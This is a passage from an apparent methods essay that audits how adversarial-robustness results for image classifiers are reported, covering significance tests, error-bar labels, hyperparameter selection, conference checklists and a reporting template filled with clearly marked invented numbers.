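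It is unclear whether the CIFAR-10 gap is real. The scores are rounded to one decimal place, so a gap of 0.7 points could mean a difference of 60 to 80 images, which puts the limit on d between 9.4% and 16.7%.

Wang and colleagues claim that the CIFAR-100 network at 34.1% leads all other baselines by at least 2 points. This is true among networks with the same architecture and the TRADES loss, where the next best scores 32.1%. But AWP with the AT loss scores 32.5% on this architecture, which reduces the lead to 1.6 points. An appendix lists a smaller Vision Transformer trained with SWA at 33.7%, 0.4 points behind. The comparison is weak evidence about TrH as a method because the architectures differ, but the claim covers all baselines, including this one.

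The larger ImageNet gap is far larger than the choice of test images could produce. The paper's introduction reports a 2.7% gain, which is the difference in percentage points between TrH with the TRADES loss (48.9%) and S2O with the AT loss (46.2%). The smaller ImageNet gap falls just short of significance in the unpaired test. It would be significant in a paired test unless the two networks' errors were almost independent, so it is probably a real difference between these two networks.

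### What the standard error leaves out

The standard error reflects only the choice of test images. Wang and colleagues give one score per configuration and don't mention repeated runs. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.7 points, as in the CIFAR experiments discussed earlier, the gap between two runs has a standard error of 0.4 to 1.0 points from training alone. The 0.7-point gap on CIFAR-10 could easily come from this variation, and the 1.6-point gap on CIFAR-100 might. The 2.6-point gap on ImageNet would still be at least 2.6 standard errors. These estimates are rough because all the networks here started from pretrained weights, which may make runs more alike.

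The results for SWA show why repeated runs would help. With the AT loss on CIFAR-100, SWA raises robust accuracy by 3.3 points on the smallest architecture, makes no difference on the second and lowers it by 1.0 on the third. On CIFAR-10 it lowers the third network's robust accuracy by 4.5 points. Sampling error from the test images is too small to explain this range. Either SWA suits some architectures much better than others or training went badly in some runs, and we can't tell which from one run each.

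The researchers also tuned the methods unequally. They first chose the shared settings, such as the learning rate, that worked best for the base method with the TRADES loss. They then tried five values of AWP's main setting. For TrH, they tried seven values of the penalty's weight and considered three schedules for it, or up to 21 combinations. They didn't tune SWA or S2O, and used values from earlier work instead.

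The paper reports the best result for each method and describes no validation images, so the best results may have been chosen using the test images. If all the settings were equally good and d were 10%, the best of 21 would score 0.42 points too high on CIFAR, and the best of five would score 0.26 points too high. The settings were surely not all equally good, so the excess is probably smaller. TrH may also have gained real robustness from its longer search, and SWA and S2O might have gained some too if they had been searched for as long. On ImageNet, luck would add at most 0.19 points, a small part of the 2.6-point lead.

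Wang and colleagues report robust accuracies under AutoAttack, which they label "AutoPGD+AutoDLR" in brackets. This appears to mean that they ran the two gradient attacks, with the cross-entropy and ratio losses, but not FAB or Square Attack. On ordinary adversarially trained networks, adding the missing attacks would probably change the accuracies little, and most of the bias from omitting them would cancel in comparisons between methods.

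There is one reason to run them anyway. For each image, the TrH penalty with the AT loss is

$$\lVert f\rVert^2\sum_k s_k(1-s_k)$$

where f is the list of features entering the last layer and s_k is the predicted probability of class k. Training can lower this penalty by shrinking the features, but also by making predictions extremely confident, which can stall the cross-entropy attack. The ratio loss should still work in that case, and nothing in the paper suggests a problem, but Square Attack would be a useful check.

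Wang and colleagues conclude that several methods perform equivalently on CIFAR and that adversarial-training research should move to larger tasks. The audit supports their main point, though "equivalently" is too strong without an equivalence test. On ImageNet, TrH leads the best rival with the same loss by more than 1 point in seven of eight comparisons. Those leads would pass the overlap rule even with CIFAR's larger standard error, so the bigger test set is not the only reason ImageNet separates the methods better.

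### Common errors in presentation

Miller notes that reports on language models usually put the top score in bold without necessarily testing whether its lead is significant. In one CIFAR-100 column of the audited table, the bolded score of 32.8% is only about 20 images ahead of 32.6%, with an unpaired p-value of 0.76. Wang and colleagues do better than most by underlining the scores that tie with the best, but such ties don't mean the methods are equal. In one CIFAR-10 column, TrH (61.7%) ties with both the base method (60.8%) and AWP (62.4%), but those two don't tie with each other. Choosing one baseline in advance and printing each method's difference from it, with an interval, avoids this problem.

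**Unlabelled error bars.** Suppose a paper reports 61.0 ± 0.5% for a method without defining the 0.5. If 0.5 is the standard error from 10,000 test images, the 95% interval extends 0.98 points to either side. If it is the standard deviation over five runs, the 95% interval for the method's average on those images extends 0.62 points. If it is the standard error over five runs, that interval extends 1.39 points. If it is already the half-width of a 95% interval, the interval extends 0.5 points.

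Readers can sometimes work out whether a reported ±0.5 points is a standard error or a 95% interval. At 61% accuracy on 10,000 images, the binomial standard error is 0.49 points, so ±0.5 is consistent with a standard error. A 95% interval that narrow would require about 36,600 images if it measured variation from the choice of images. CIFAR's test set has only 10,000, so the interval would have to measure some other source of variation.

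**Overlap as a test.** The label also determines what a gap between two error bars means. The next table gives the p-value for two bars of equal length that just touch. The correlation in the table is between the two networks' outcomes on the same images.

| What each bar shows | p-value when the bars just touch |
|---|---|
| One standard error, independent outcomes | 0.16 |
| One standard error, correlation 0.5 | 0.046 |
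| 95% interval, independent outcomes | 0.006 |
| 95% interval, correlation 0.5 | 0.0001 |
| One standard deviation over three runs | 0.07 |
| One standard deviation over five runs | 0.013 |

The last two rows use Welch's test and cover only the variation between runs. None of the six bars gives exactly a 5% test, although one-standard-error bars come close if the correlation is about 0.5. With an interval for the difference itself, readers don't have to guess from the bars.

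Robust accuracy can be reported with too many decimals or too few. On 512 images, one image is worth 0.2 points, so 61.7% already identifies the count as 316 and the second decimal in 61.72% adds nothing. With a standard error of 2.1 points, "62%" is precise enough for prose. Extra decimals can still help a reader work out how a score was obtained. A deterministic network tested once on 1,000 images cannot score 61.73%, so that figure must be an average or come from a different number of images. Rounding too much hides the exact count, which is why the 0.7-point gap could mean anything from 60 to 80 images. Printing the count of robust images next to a rounded percentage solves both problems.

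**Percent and percentage points.** A rise from 40% to 42% is a gain of 2 points, or 5% in relative terms. Reading "a 5% improvement" as 5 points would give an unpaired z-score of 7.2 on 10,000 images instead of the correct 2.9. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten times as much training data reduces the attack success rate by 3.2% on average, but the fitted equation shows that this means 3.2 points. The average success rate in the experiments is 30.3%, so a 3.2-point drop would be a relative reduction of about 10%.

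### What conferences and checklists ask for

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has authors answer a checklist that covers whether they reported error bars and how they chose their hyperparameters (NeurIPS, 2022). In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) traces how the question about error bars grew over the next two years. He calls this growth "statistics creep" and blames it on lobbying by an unknown person.

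Zimmerli and colleagues include a recent version of the checklist in their paper. Under the checklist, authors should report "error bars suitably and correctly defined" or other information on statistical significance, at least for the experiments behind the main claims. They should name the source of variation, such as the initial weights or the train/test split, explain the calculation and its assumptions, and make it "clear whether the error bar is the standard deviation or the standard error". They may use bars of one standard error if they label them. They should avoid symmetric bars that include impossible values, as a Wald interval can for a network that is robust on almost no images.

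The request to name the source of variation is worth keeping, though Recht may be right that the rules have grown too long. Naming the source would have made clear what DiffPure's ±0.39% covered. The NeurIPS question does not mention paired comparisons, so authors can answer "yes" and still leave readers unable to test a difference properly.

Authors can also answer "no", as Zimmerli and colleagues do, leaving the justification blank. Their main result is a trend fitted across 36 networks, so the missing error bar is for the slope, and it would depend largely on which networks they chose. This one paper doesn't show how often others comply.

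*Paper information checklist*, a copy of the NeurIPS instructions, gives the amount of computation required as an example of a proper justification for omitting error bars. That is reasonable for error bars that require repeated adversarial training, but not for the error from the choice of test images, which anyone can calculate from the saved outcomes in a fraction of a second.

Two other checklists include information missing from the audited table. The *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* has items for the exact number of training and evaluation runs and the range of hyperparameters considered. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a language-processing conference, also has one for the validation score behind every test score. With those scores, readers of the audited table would know whether the researchers had tuned on the test images.

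### A reporting template

Miller suggests printing the number of test items and putting each standard error in brackets below its score. He also suggests a second table that lists the differences between models, with their standard errors, confidence intervals and correlations. For robust accuracy, the counts b and c are more useful than a correlation, because readers can use them to run any version of McNemar's test. Here b is the number of images on which only the first network is robust, and c is the number on which only the second is.

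The template below follows this idea, with invented numbers for a new method A and a baseline B.

| Item | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Claim, fixed before testing | A gives higher robust accuracy than B with the same architecture and training data |
| Test set and threat model | All 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 exactly |
| Attack | All four AutoAttack components, then MultiTargeted on the survivors; no gradient-blocking parts in either network |
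| Selection rule | Eight settings per method; settings and checkpoints chosen by PGD accuracy on 1,000 held-out training images; test images used once |
| Released networks | Seed 0 of each method, chosen in advance |
| Robust images (standard error) | A: 5,710, or 57.10% (0.49); B: 5,620, or 56.20% (0.50) |
| Disagreements | b = 640, c = 550, d = 11.9% |
| Difference between the released networks | 0.90 points, 95% interval 0.22 to 1.58, McNemar p = 0.009 |
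| Scores of A, seeds 0 to 4 | 57.10, 56.42, 56.85, 56.58, 56.95; mean 56.78, standard deviation 0.28 |
| Scores of B, seeds 0 to 4 | 56.20, 56.62, 56.35, 56.75, 56.03; mean 56.39, standard deviation 0.30 |
| Difference between the methods on these images | 0.39 points, 95% interval −0.03 to 0.81, Welch p = 0.06 |
| Difference allowing for new images as well | 0.39 points, 95% interval −0.16 to 0.94 |
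| Files | Weights, and one outcome per image for all ten networks |

The last interval uses the formula that accounts for both the choice of images and the variation between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.20 for the per-image difference in the methods' success rates.

In this example, released network A is significantly more robust than released network B, but five runs per method do not show whether method A is better than method B. An abstract could accurately say, "Our released network's robust accuracy is 0.90 percentage points higher than the baseline's (95% interval 0.22 to 1.58). Over five training runs per method, the average gain was 0.39 points (−0.03 to 0.81), which is inconclusive."

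At one bit per image, a network's outcomes on CIFAR-10 take up only 1.25 kilobytes. Recording which AutoAttack component broke each image is also worthwhile, because readers could then spot, for instance, a network that only Square Attack could break.

A table with many methods needs disagreement counts for each pair of methods. In *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, which describes work on a collection of language-model tests, Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) warn that leaderboards without standard errors make every small gap look meaningful. The number of pairs grows only with the square of the number of models, although they say it grows exponentially and so makes comparing more than two models hard. Ten networks make 45 pairs, so all the counts fit in a small appendix table, and anyone with the outcome files can compute them.

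Only the repeated training runs take much compute. A group that can train only one network per method can still fill in every row of the template except those on seeds and on the difference between the methods. Its claim should be about only the two networks it trained.
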